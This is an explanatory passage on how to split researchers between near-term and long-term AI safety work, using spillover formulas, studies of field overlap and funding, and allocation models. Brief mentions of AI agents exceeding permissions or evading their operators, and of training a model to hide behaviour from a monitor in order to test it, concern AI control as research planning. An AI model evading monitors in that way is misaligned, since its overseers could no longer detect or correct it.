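The values in the table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | Share of academic AI work that improves capabilities | 80% |
| S | Share that is short-term safety work | 5% |
| CS | Share of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety | 10% |
| SL | Share of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety | 10% |

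The relevant share is then 1.3%. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. With 90,000, the formula gives 1,170 people. He then assumed that their work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI, making them equivalent to 234 dedicated researchers. For comparison, he cited a review of 2019 that covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the dedicated field.

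SL appears in both parts of the formula, so halving it halves the answer. The formula also gives a spillover rate. In this example, one academic working on short-term safety counts as 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of a dedicated researcher, and the total is large only because there are so many academics.

Most commenters thought Leech's discount was too small. One argued that alignment needs focused attention, and guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the valuable work. If there were 100 of them, the 1,170 academics would be worth only 43 dedicated researchers, a discount of about 96%. The commenter also noted that Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions over two decades, and named two from the dedicated field in a single recent year that seemed more important. Leech replied that he had listed only those he happened to know.

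Another commenter was unsure how much less valuable research on a relevant topic is when the researcher doesn't have the long-term risk in mind. The loss might be 10% of the value or 98%. If it is large, persuading academics to adjust their aims could achieve more than hiring new people.

Others questioned what the total would mean even if it were right. Most causes have a large neighbouring field. Many academics study animals, for instance, but few people would conclude from this that animal welfare gets enough attention. Work on some parts of the problem is also useless without work on others. If a safe system needs both sound goals and robustness to unusual inputs, a thousand people working on robustness can't make up for nobody working on goals.

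A commenter who was deploying AI in hospital radiology thought Leech had missed how much safety work companies do, because he had looked only at academia. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models robust. The commenter also believed that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions showed little about how models work inside, so a popular field with a relevant name may contribute almost nothing.

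Leech later thought that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound, which seems about right. The argument gives the director a reason to check what academics and companies are already doing before she adds a researcher to robustness work, but it doesn't show that long-term safety as a whole has enough people. Leech doubted that it should change the priority of the cause.

### Estimating a spillover rate for one project

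A rough estimate for a near-term project needs four numbers:

**spillover rate ≈ relevant share × (chance the method works on stronger systems ÷ the same chance for dedicated work) − harm to the long-term problem**

Suppose the reliability team wants to build a monitor for customer-service agents. The director judges that 40% of the project concerns agents exceeding their permissions, which also matters for loss of control. She gives the monitor a 15% chance of working on much stronger agents, compared with 30% for a project designed for them. Because the dedicated project may fail too, she divides 15% by 30% to get 0.5, then multiplies by 0.4 to get 0.2. She subtracts 0.05 because a monitor that works well now might lead companies to trust stronger agents too soon. The result is 0.15, so ten people working on the monitor would count as one and a half working on loss of control.

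She can't measure any of these numbers precisely, but some questions would help her avoid large mistakes:

- **Does the problem persist in stronger models?** She should compare several generations from the same developer. If it is disappearing, the relevant share is close to zero.
- **What does the method need that a stronger system might take away?** RLHF needs people who can judge the answers, and monitoring a chain of thought needs reasoning that people can follow.
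- **Has the method already worked on a newer generation without major changes?** This is better evidence than another success on the model for which the team designed it.
- **Could a method that will later fail pass the same test?** The team can try to build one, for example by training a model to hide the behaviour that the monitor should catch.
- **Would a company do the work anyway?** If so, the institute adds only the time it saves, for the near-term harm as well as the long-term one.
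- **Could the result help someone build more powerful systems sooner?** If it could, she should subtract more for harm, and the rate may fall below zero.

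## Checking whether the two kinds of work compete for attention, money and people

Two projects can affect each other even if they share no technique. For example, a minister who spends an afternoon on human extinction has less time for biased hiring software. If near-term and long-term work draw on the same attention, money or people, the director has to subtract the loss to one from the benefit of expanding the other. Otherwise, she may be able to expand one without taking from the other.

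In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2018) considered attention, money and people separately and found little conflict between the two kinds of work. She thought media coverage of superintelligence was mostly alarmist and did more harm than good, so journalists could give nearly all their airtime to current systems. She also argued that the main donors to long-term work, such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk, would probably not have paid for anything else, and that few researchers had moved between the fields because the two attracted different kinds of people. But she gave no figures, and she was writing almost five years before ChatGPT was released.

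### The distraction argument

Critics of long-term work say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now. The 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price criticised described two ways this could happen. The image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

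Many specialists in AI ethics agreed. That spring an open letter called for a pause in AI development and cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Four of the paper's authors objected. They liked some of the letter's proposals but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. (DAIR is the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms.)

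The argument that the two kinds of work compete is strongest for institutions, because it can hold even if nobody stops caring about present harms. Suppose a legislature has time for one AI law this year and writes it for the few largest models. The law would not cover a landlord's biased tenant-screening software, even if every legislator opposes discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who call the result a visibility gap around documented harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* could be an example, since it has no heading for bias or privacy loss.

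### What extinction headlines do to public concern

The best experimental evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the US, the second had 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK, and the third had 4,800 in the US.

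Three of the four groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes (capability), how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened (impact).

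The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

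| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes go against the distraction argument, though only one is statistically significant. The exception, a fall in perceived impact, narrowly missed significance in the second study and did not recur in the third. The third study's unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a large fall is unlikely. Participants in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them.

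Participants could rate both bias and extinction highly, but a committee has to divide its hearing time between them. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments are good evidence against a simple effect on individual opinion, but they don't test what legislators, funders or laboratories do.

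### What happened to laws and searches

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at institutions more directly in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They split the distraction argument into four claimed effects of talking about extinction. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

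| Claimed effect | Main reply |
| --- | --- |
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates | Executives are influential in many industries, and they usually play risks down, as tobacco companies did |
| Companies steer debate towards future risks | They also respond to present ones: Google took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after inaccurate and biased pictures |
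| Politicians legislate for future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The replies show that present harms still got attention, but not how much they would have got otherwise. California's legislature also spent time on the vetoed bill. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. Still, the critics' causal claims have even less evidence, and the paper concedes that some distraction is possible.

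Swoboda and colleagues also draw on an observational review from late 2023, which compared Google searches before and after extinction risk became major news that spring. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches about algorithmic bias rose by an estimated 0.2, but the confidence interval just included zero. These figures can show cause and effect only if nothing apart from general interest in AI drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely.

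When the survey experiments came out, at least one prominent critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought events had supported neither its claimed effect on individual opinion nor its claimed effect on the coalitions that lobby for policy. He cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. He thought it showed that the safety and ethics camps benefited from each other even though they rarely cooperated.

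### Which messages move people to act

Campaigners who want both kinds of risk on the agenda still have to choose what to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the US in October 2025. Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages at random, and participants had to pick the most and least compelling, whereas a rating scale would have let them score all four the same.

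Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The method only compares messages with one another, so coming last doesn't show that extinction messages have no effect. The survey also measures only what people find compelling, and we don't know how many would sign a petition or call a politician.

Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and are worried about extinction. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because this could create public demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks, which is close to what Krakovna suggested seven years earlier. They didn't test whether such rules would reduce those risks, and the rules could easily fail to. For example, a law that keeps children away from companion chatbots might do nothing about an agent that evades its operators.

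So attention to one kind of AI harm can help the other, at least among the public. The two probably do compete within a single parliamentary committee or newspaper, but nobody has measured how much. Price accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks this is a reason to plan for both kinds of risk together, since the same regulators will have to deal with both.

### Whether the money comes from one budget

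Krakovna described funding as two growing pies that hardly overlap. The grants in the table, from the same 2023 review as the search data, give this some support. Ford and MacArthur are large American foundations that fund work on present harms.

| Funder and recipient | New grant in 2021 | New grant in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ford to Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m over 5 years | $1.33m over 3 years |
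| Ford to DAIR | $1.00m over 3 years | $1.10m over 2 years |
| MacArthur to Algorithmic Justice League | None listed | $0.50m over 2 years |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20m over 2 years | $0.35m over 2 years |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $1.00m over 2 years | None listed |

If we spread each grant evenly over its term, the new grants were worth about $1.0 million a year in 2021 and $1.4 million in 2023. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years.

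This evidence is weak, because it covers only three organisations, and foundations often plan grants many months ahead. Funding for work on present harms could also have grown faster if extinction had stayed out of the news. But the evidence counts against the idea that this funding disappeared as soon as long-term risks became well known.

Near-term and long-term work have always shared a little of their money and people. The Future of Life Institute's first grant programme paid for some work on current legal and economic issues. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Institute staff who do this work are spending a long-term organisation's time on a near-term harm. The overlap is probably larger at AI companies, where one safety budget may have to cover both a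 chatbot's effect on users' mental health and a model's tendency to deceive. As an example of a real trade-off, Swoboda and colleagues say that cleaning bias and toxic language out of training data may be a priority for reducing present harms but do nothing to reduce existential ones.

A grant that a donor restricts to one purpose can end up paying for another. Suppose the director has $2 million that she can spend as she likes and splits it equally between privacy and loss of control. A donor then gives her $1 million for privacy only. If she moves her own privacy money to loss of control, privacy still has $1 million and loss of control now has $2 million. The donor has in effect paid for work on loss of control, although the accounts show a privacy grant. To measure what a restricted grant adds, she has to estimate what she would have spent on that work without it.

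### Whether the researchers are the same people

The largest study of how the two research communities connect is by Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. "Ethics" here mostly means work on present harms such as bias, while "safety" includes robustness and jailbreaks as well as long-term risks, so the division is only roughly the director's. They:

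1. collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025;
2. kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442;
3. scored each paper by the safety share of its keyword matches, so that 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics and anything between means mixed;
4. scored authors in the same way from their papers, and mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

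In one study, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, compared with around 50% if the authors had paired up at random, so the separation is real. But the study also classes 51% of these authors as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two closed communities.

The published percentages suggest an explanation. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent for ethics was 68.2%. For every 100 safety–safety ties, that implies about 36 safety–ethics ties and 77 ethics–ethics ties. The within-community share is then 177 out of 213, or 83.1%, with no ties left over for a mixed category. But under the strict labels, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never share a paper, because the paper would make at least one of them mixed. So the calculation must have sorted authors into two sides more loosely.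 Someone who writes mostly on safety and sometimes on fairness would probably count as a safety researcher, and the total would leave out much of their work across the two fields.

The 51% may also be too high because the safety list includes "AI transparency" and the ethics list includes "transparency", so a single phrase can make a paper look mixed. The true crossover is probably between the two figures.

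Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors a chain of co-authors could connect.

| Longest chain allowed | Safety to safety | Ethics to ethics | Safety to ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a safety researcher than another ethics researcher. This looks more like one well-connected field and one looser field than two isolated groups, though they have somewhat fewer links between them than chance would produce.

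The researchers also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the fields. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore comes from a general feature of co-authorship, which is that a few prolific people connect everyone else.

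None of this shows whether one field takes researchers from the other. Finding out would require following individual careers or asking new graduates which other jobs they considered. Krakovna's claim that the loss was negligible relied partly on long-term safety being a tiny field, and that reason is weaker now that the field has grown a lot. Any competition is probably strongest for machine-learning graduates and engineers, who could take a job in either field.

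Separation also limits how much one field can learn from the other. The earlier estimate of the customer-service monitor's spillover rate (0.2, minus 0.05 for possible harm) assumed that the people working on loss of control would know about the monitor and use it. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the calculation becomes

**spillover rate = 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.05**

Ten people working on the monitor would then count as half a researcher on loss of control, instead of one and a half. Co-authorship probably understates how much the fields learn from each other, because people also read papers by researchers they have never worked with. Within her own institute, the director can easily raise the 50%, for instance by having someone from the loss-of-control team help design the monitor. Roytburg and Miller suggest shared tests, such as one that requires a model to both resist jailbreaks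 and treat groups fairly.

### Telling whether a budget is fixed

The director can measure competition by looking at what happened the last time one kind of work grew:

**displacement = fall in one kind of work ÷ rise in the other**

Displacement is measured against what would have happened otherwise, so it includes cases where a team grows less than planned. Suppose a new grant pays for ten researchers on loss of control, and the fairness team then hires two fewer people than planned because both teams wanted the same engineers. Displacement is 0.2. If the ten new researchers have a spillover rate of 0.1 towards fairness, their work helps fairness as much as one additional fairness researcher would, so fairness still loses the equivalent of one person overall. Displacement is 1 with a completely fixed budget and zero with separate budgets.

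She will often have to decide before she has such a record. Some signs are visible in advance.

| Resource | Suggests a fixed budget | Suggests separate or growing budgets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policymakers' attention | One committee has time for one AI bill | Different committees handle the two issues, or one bill can cover both |
| Money | A funder sets the total first and then divides it | The donor would otherwise give to something outside AI |
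| New staff | Both teams make offers to the same candidates | Candidates for one team would turn down the other |
| Existing staff | The institute can't add posts | A grant pays for new posts and the people to manage them |

A project can compete for people without competing for money. A donor might offer new money for five privacy researchers when the only qualified applicants already work on the institute's security team. Hiring them would take staff away from security, at least until the institute could train or recruit others. The institute's existing 100 posts are a simpler case, because each person assigned to one harm is unavailable for the rest.

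## Calculating how to split a fixed pool of researchers

Once the director has settled on weights for the harms and rough spillover rates, she has to turn them into numbers of people. The arithmetic is easiest with two problems, near-term risks and long-term risks. She puts x of her N researchers on near-term work and the remaining y = N − x on long-term work.

### The rule of equal marginal value

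Start from any split and imagine moving one researcher from long-term to near-term work. If that person would do more good in the new job than in the old one, the move is worth making, and so is the next one, until the gain from moving someone no longer exceeds the loss. At the best split, then,

**marginal value of near-term work = marginal value of long-term work**

A problem should get the whole pool only if the next researcher would still do more good there when everyone is already working on it. Otherwise the pool should be split, though not necessarily into equal teams.

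To get actual numbers, the director needs a formula for how value grows with the size of a team. A common choice is the natural logarithm, ln:

**total value = w₁ ln x + w₂ ln y**

Here w₁ is the weight of the near-term problem and w₂ that of the long-term one. With this formula, the next near-term researcher adds about w₁/x, so she adds half as much to a team of 40 as to a team of 20. Making the two marginal values equal gives

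**w₁/x = w₂/y, so x = N × w₁/(w₁ + w₂)**

Each problem gets a share of the researchers equal to its share of the total weight. With 100 researchers, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, that means 25 people on near-term risks and 75 on long-term ones. These weights are illustrative, and the examples below keep them so that readers can compare the results.

| Near-term staff | Long-term staff | Value of the next near-term researcher | Value of the next long-term researcher | Better move |
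| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90 | 0.100 | 0.033 | Towards near-term |
| 25 | 75 | 0.040 | 0.040 | None |
| 50 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.060 | Towards long-term |

The same rule works for all ten harm categories. A category with 8% of the total weight gets eight people.

A weight in this formula combines how much a harm counts with how far research can reduce it. The director can calculate a problem's weight by multiplying the value of one more researcher by the number already working on that problem. In the earlier example, one more researcher saved 10 lives by working on misinformation and 80 by working on catastrophe. If those figures apply when each problem has 50 researchers, the weights are 500 and 4,000, a ratio of 1 to 8, and the best split is about 11% on misinformation and 89% on catastrophe.

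Small mistakes in the split waste little effort. With weights of 1 and 3, 100 people split 50:50 produce as much value as 88 people split in the best way, so the even split wastes the equivalent of 12 researchers. A 35:65 split wastes only about two. The director therefore has little reason to argue over whether 25 or 30 is right.

### Why logarithmic returns are a common assumption

If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of a team adds the same amount of value. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns when nobody knows how hard a problem is.

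Suppose a problem has a fixed difficulty, meaning the amount of work needed to solve it, and doing any less achieves nothing. The director thinks the difficulty could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years and has no reason to favour any part of that range. She can reasonably give each of the four tenfold steps in the range the same probability, 25%. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years then raises her chance of success from 0 to 25%. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises it to 50%, but takes ten times as much additional work.

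If L is the lowest plausible difficulty and U the highest, then

**chance of success within n researcher-years = ln(n/L) ÷ ln(U/L)**

**extra chance from one more researcher-year = 1 ÷ (n × ln(U/L))**

In the example, one more researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points after 100 researcher-years and 0.011 after 1,000.

These are her estimates before work starts. If 100 researcher-years pass without success, she can rule out the easiest cases, and the chance for the next year rises to 0.14%. The chance still falls roughly in proportion to the work already done. The same is true of the Pareto distribution, a different model of ignorance with a long tail of very hard cases.

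The Global Priorities Project applies this reasoning only to problems whose difficulty people can't guess to within an order of magnitude. Its rough test is that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing the true difficulty. Checking 10,000 medical records for leaks would fail the test, because a team can time the first hundred and estimate the rest. A problem may also have a slow but certain solution, and then the returns jump when enough people are available to carry it out. If the problem may be impossible, the director should multiply the value of working on it by the chance that it can be solved.

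A research field contains many problems, and Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in a follow-up that its total output should also grow roughly logarithmically. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the US show the same pattern, which fits logarithmic returns, but approvals could have stayed flat for other reasons, such as stricter regulation. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) also reports diminishing returns to research money, though returns can diminish without being logarithmic.

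Cotton-Barratt expects better returns at the very start of a field and worse ones near its end. One study he cites found that the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. When returns diminish more slowly, the best split assigns more people to the problem with the larger weight. If both of the director's problems had square-root returns, the best ratio of long-term to near-term staff would be the square of the ratio of the weights, or 9 to 1, so only 10 people would work on near-term risks instead of 25.

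### Adding spillovers

So far each researcher has helped only one problem. Let a be the spillover rate from near-term to long-term work, and b the rate in the other direction. The near-term problem then has the equivalent of x + by dedicated researchers, and the long-term problem has y + ax. The director wants to maximise

**w₁ ln(x + by) + w₂ ln(y + ax)**

If she moves one person from long-term to near-term work, the near-term problem gains that person but loses the help they used to provide from the other team, so its effective staff rises by 1 − b. The long-term problem loses 1 − a for the same reason. At the best split, the gain and the loss are equal:

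**w₁(1 − b)/(x + by) = w₂(1 − a)/(y + ax)**

Rearranging gives the ratio between the two effective teams:

**(x + by)/(y + ax) = w₁(1 − b)/(w₂(1 − a))**

This holds if both teams have some staff and both rates are below 1. If the formula gives a negative number for one team, that team should get no researchers. The table shows the results for 100 researchers and weights of 1 and 3.

| Rate from near-term to long-term (a) | Rate from long-term to near-term (b) | Best near-term staff | Effective near-term staff | Effective long-term staff |
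| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.75 or more | 0 | 100 | 100 | 75 or more |
| 0 | 0.25 or more | 0 | 25 or more | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| −0.2 | 0 | About 21 | About 21 | 75 |

When only one kind of work helps with the other, the best split shifts toward the kind that helps. At a = 0.5, the director moves 25 more people to near-term risks, even though she cares three times as much about long-term ones. The effective staff on long-term risks stays at 75, because the 50 near-term researchers do the work of 25 long-term ones. At a = 0.75, near-term work alone provides an effective long-term staff of 75, so nobody needs to work on long-term risks directly.

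Strong spillovers in both directions favour concentrating researchers on the problem with the larger weight. At a = b = 0.5, putting all 100 researchers on long-term risks still gives the near-term problem the equivalent of 50 researchers. Putting 25 on near-term risks and 75 on long-term risks would give the near-term problem the equivalent of 62.5 researchers and the long-term problem 87.5. Moving those 25 people to long-term work therefore cuts the near-term effort by 20% and raises the long-term effort by 14%, which is worthwhile if the long-term problem counts three times as much.

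When the two rates are equal, it becomes best to put all the researchers on one problem once the shared rate reaches the smaller weight divided by the larger, which is one third here. If the weights are also equal, a 50:50 split is best at any shared rate below 1, because neither problem is a better one to concentrate on.

Such high rates may be rare. The earlier estimates for the customer-service monitor were only 0.15 and 0.05. If all near-term work had a rate of 0.15 and long-term work didn't help near-term work at all, the best size for the near-term team would be 29 people. At 0.05 it would be 26. Rates of this size are a reason to prefer some projects over others, but they hardly change the overall split.

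### Counting the people she doesn't direct

The value of her next researcher also depends on outside effort. Suppose 100 people elsewhere already work on near-term risks, nobody elsewhere works on long-term ones, and there are no spillovers. The total value is now

**w₁ ln(100 + x) + w₂ ln(y)**

If she directed all 200 people, with weights of 1 and 3, she would put 50 on near-term risks and 150 on long-term ones. The 100 outsiders already working on near-term risks are twice that ideal number, and she can't move them, so all 100 of her own researchers should work on long-term risks. Even the last of them adds about 0.03 there, compared with 0.01 for the first she might assign to near-term risks.

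Her institute would then seem not to care about present harms, although they have a quarter of the weight in the calculation. Conversely, an institute that cares mostly about catastrophe should work on near-term harms if enough other people already work on catastrophe.

The real numbers are much less certain, because the 2025 headcount of about 1,100 has no near-term equivalent. If we take 1,100 as the long-term total and keep the same weights, the best decision depends heavily on the missing number:

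| Outsiders working on near-term risks | Her near-term staff | Her long-term staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than about 267 | 100 | 0 |
| 300 | 75 | 25 |
| 400 or more | 0 | 100 |

A small institute in a large field should usually concentrate on one problem. Its staff are too few to change the marginal value of a researcher on each problem much, so the better problem for its first researcher is often still the better one for its hundredth. A government that funds most of the field has more reason to split its money, because its spending can change those values substantially.

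Spillovers from outsiders' work count as well. If near-term work has a spillover rate of 0.6 and nothing flows back, the 100 outsiders in the first example also help with long-term risks, and 25 of the director's staff should join them on near-term work. She should also consider whether outsiders will react to her decision. If other funders withdraw three researchers for every ten she adds, adding ten produces a net gain of only seven.

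### A general result for many fields

Economists have studied the same problem for whole countries. Liu and Ma (2024), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, ask how a country should divide its scientists among fields when discoveries in one field help later research in others. Their answer is

**γ = ρ/(ρ + λ) × β × (I − Ω/(1 + ρ/λ))⁻¹**

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| γ | The share of scientists that each field should get |
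| β | How much people value what each field produces directly |
| Ω | A table of how much each field's research draws on knowledge from every field, including its own; each row adds up to 1 |
| I | The identity matrix, which stands for a world where each field draws only on itself |
| ρ | The discount rate: how much less a benefit counts if it comes later |
| λ | How quickly new discoveries add to a field's knowledge |

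The inverse matrix adds up a chain of effects. A discovery in semiconductors improves computers, which then speed up research on drugs, which may in turn help some other field. Each step counts for less than the one before because it happens later. The formula is easier to read when rearranged:

**γ = ρ/(ρ + λ) × β + λ/(ρ + λ) × γΩ**

The best allocation is a weighted average of what people want directly, β, and what researchers in all fields build on, γΩ. A patient planner, who has a low ρ, gives more weight to the second. An infinitely patient one would ignore direct demand and choose the allocation that makes the economy grow fastest.

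We can try this on the director's two problems with invented numbers. Suppose people directly value progress on near-term and long-term risks in the ratio 25 to 75. Suppose also that near-term research draws 90% on its own past results and 10% on long-term research, while long-term research draws equally on both.

| Effective discount rate (ρ/λ) | Best near-term share |
| --- | --- |
| Extremely high | 25% |
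| 10 | 28% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 75% |
| Close to 0 | 83% |

In this calculation, giving more weight to the future shifts researchers towards near-term work, because long-term research builds on near-term research more than the other way round. So someone who cares about the distant future should not automatically choose the work labelled "long-term". If near-term research drew mostly on long-term research instead, giving more weight to the future would favour long-term work.

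The result depends on strong assumptions. One planner controls a fixed number of scientists, every field eventually helps every other, returns within each field are logarithmic, and the strength of the links between fields stays the same as knowledge grows. Liu and Ma show that when the strength of the links changes, the formula no longer gives the exact best allocation but still approximates it for small changes around steady growth.

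Their model also treats spillovers differently from the director's formula. Her formula lets a near-term researcher replace a fraction of a long-term one, so a large enough spillover leaves one team with nobody. In their model, knowledge from other fields makes a field's own scientists more productive but doesn't replace them. A field without scientists discovers nothing, so every field that people value directly keeps some staff. Her formula fits if the privacy team produces a tool that works unchanged on agents that evade controls, since the tool replaces some long-term work. If the team produces an idea that the loss-of-control team still has to develop, their model fits and she needs people on both teams.

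Liu and Ma estimated the links between fields from citations in more than 36 million patents. They found that a field's output rose after advances in the fields it drew on, but not after advances in the fields that drew on it. This supports treating the two spillover rates separately. They also calculated that dividing research better would be worth as much to the US as raising consumption by about 8% in every year. That figure depends on their model as well as the patent data, so it is less certain than the finding about the direction of spillovers.

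Countries that get most of their knowledge from abroad have less reason to invest in the fields that other fields build on. About 70% of the citations in US patents go to other US patents, while the domestic share is well below half in China, South Korea and Germany. The director's institute is more like a very small country, because most of the basic knowledge her staff use comes from elsewhere and will be available whatever she does. Even if she is very patient, she should therefore put less into foundational work than the closed model suggests.

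### Spillovers measured in medical research

Nobody has measured a spillover rate between near-term and long-term AI safety. Medicine is one of the better comparisons, because a single agency, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), pays for research on many diseases. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured how NIH grants affected patents held by companies.

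The NIH may give more money to subjects that are already promising, so comparing subjects by funding alone would mislead. Azoulay and colleagues therefore looked for subjects that got extra money by luck. Committees of scientists rank the applications in each scientific subject, and institutes organised mostly by disease then fund them in order of rank until their money runs out. Chance largely determines which applications near the cut-off get funded. Some subjects had more winners there than expected, and the researchers used these windfalls to estimate what extra money achieves. Their data covered 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and patents up to 2012.

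An extra $10 million in funding led to about 2.7 more company patents in related areas. Separate estimates by disease were 1.4 more patents for the disease the money was meant for and 2.2 more for other diseases. Because these were estimated separately, they don't add up to 2.7. For example, the cancer institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps people working on ageing.

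Dividing 2.2 by 1.4 gives a spillover rate of 1.6, but this is the rate for all other diseases combined. The study had 17 institutes, so if the benefit were spread evenly over the other 16, each would get about 0.14 patents, and the rate between any two diseases would be about 0.1. With a rate of 0.1 in both directions, the director's best near-term team would shrink from 25 to 19.

Which figure to use depends on whether someone cares about only one other disease (about 0.1) or all of them (the full 2.2). Similarly, if all ten of the director's harm categories count equally and have equal marginal returns, a project that helps each of the other nine at a rate of 0.1 does almost as much good outside its own category as within it.

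The estimates are imprecise, however, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.1 to 4.3 patents for other diseases and slightly below zero to 3.1 for the intended one. Patents are also a poor measure of better health. Diseases share underlying biology, which basic research can explain for all of them at once, while a fix for one company's chatbot probably helps other problems much less.

Company patenting also rose overall, so public money didn't simply replace private research. This suggests that outside effort need not fall when a new funder arrives, at least in medicine. But the benefits came slowly. Only a fifth of the grants awarded from 1980 to 1985 produced research that a patent cited within ten years. The director's simple formula treats spillovers as immediate, so it overstates the value of those that arrive too late to help.

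### When the formula gives the wrong answer

**A team can be too small to achieve anything.** Under the plain logarithm, leaving a problem with nobody working on it is infinitely bad, so the best split always puts at least a few people on each one if there are no spillovers or outsiders. Suppose instead that a team of n people achieves nothing until n exceeds a minimum, m, and that its value is then w ln(n/m). With a minimum of 10, the 25:75 split is worth 6.96 and putting everyone on long-term risks is worth 6.91, so splitting is slightly better. With a minimum of 12, the figures are 6.23 and 6.36, so the director should put everyone on long-term risks. For a real team, the minimum might be the number of people needed to train models, run evaluations and maintain the software.

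If each new colleague makes the others more productive, returns can increase with team size, and equalizing marginal values can produce the worst split. Suppose 100 researchers are available, and assigning x of them to near-term risks and y to long-term risks produces a total value of x² + 3y². The marginal values are equal at 75 near-term and 25 long-term researchers, where the total is 7,500. Putting everyone on near-term risks gives 10,000, and putting everyone on long-term risks gives 30,000. A director can catch this mistake by also calculating the value of putting everyone on one problem.

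Returns may also increase at first and diminish later. Kitcher (1990), in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, studied how scientists should divide themselves between rival methods, and one of the curves he considered has this shape. Suppose a project is certain to succeed with 100 people, and with n people its chance of success is

**3(n/100)² − 2(n/100)³**
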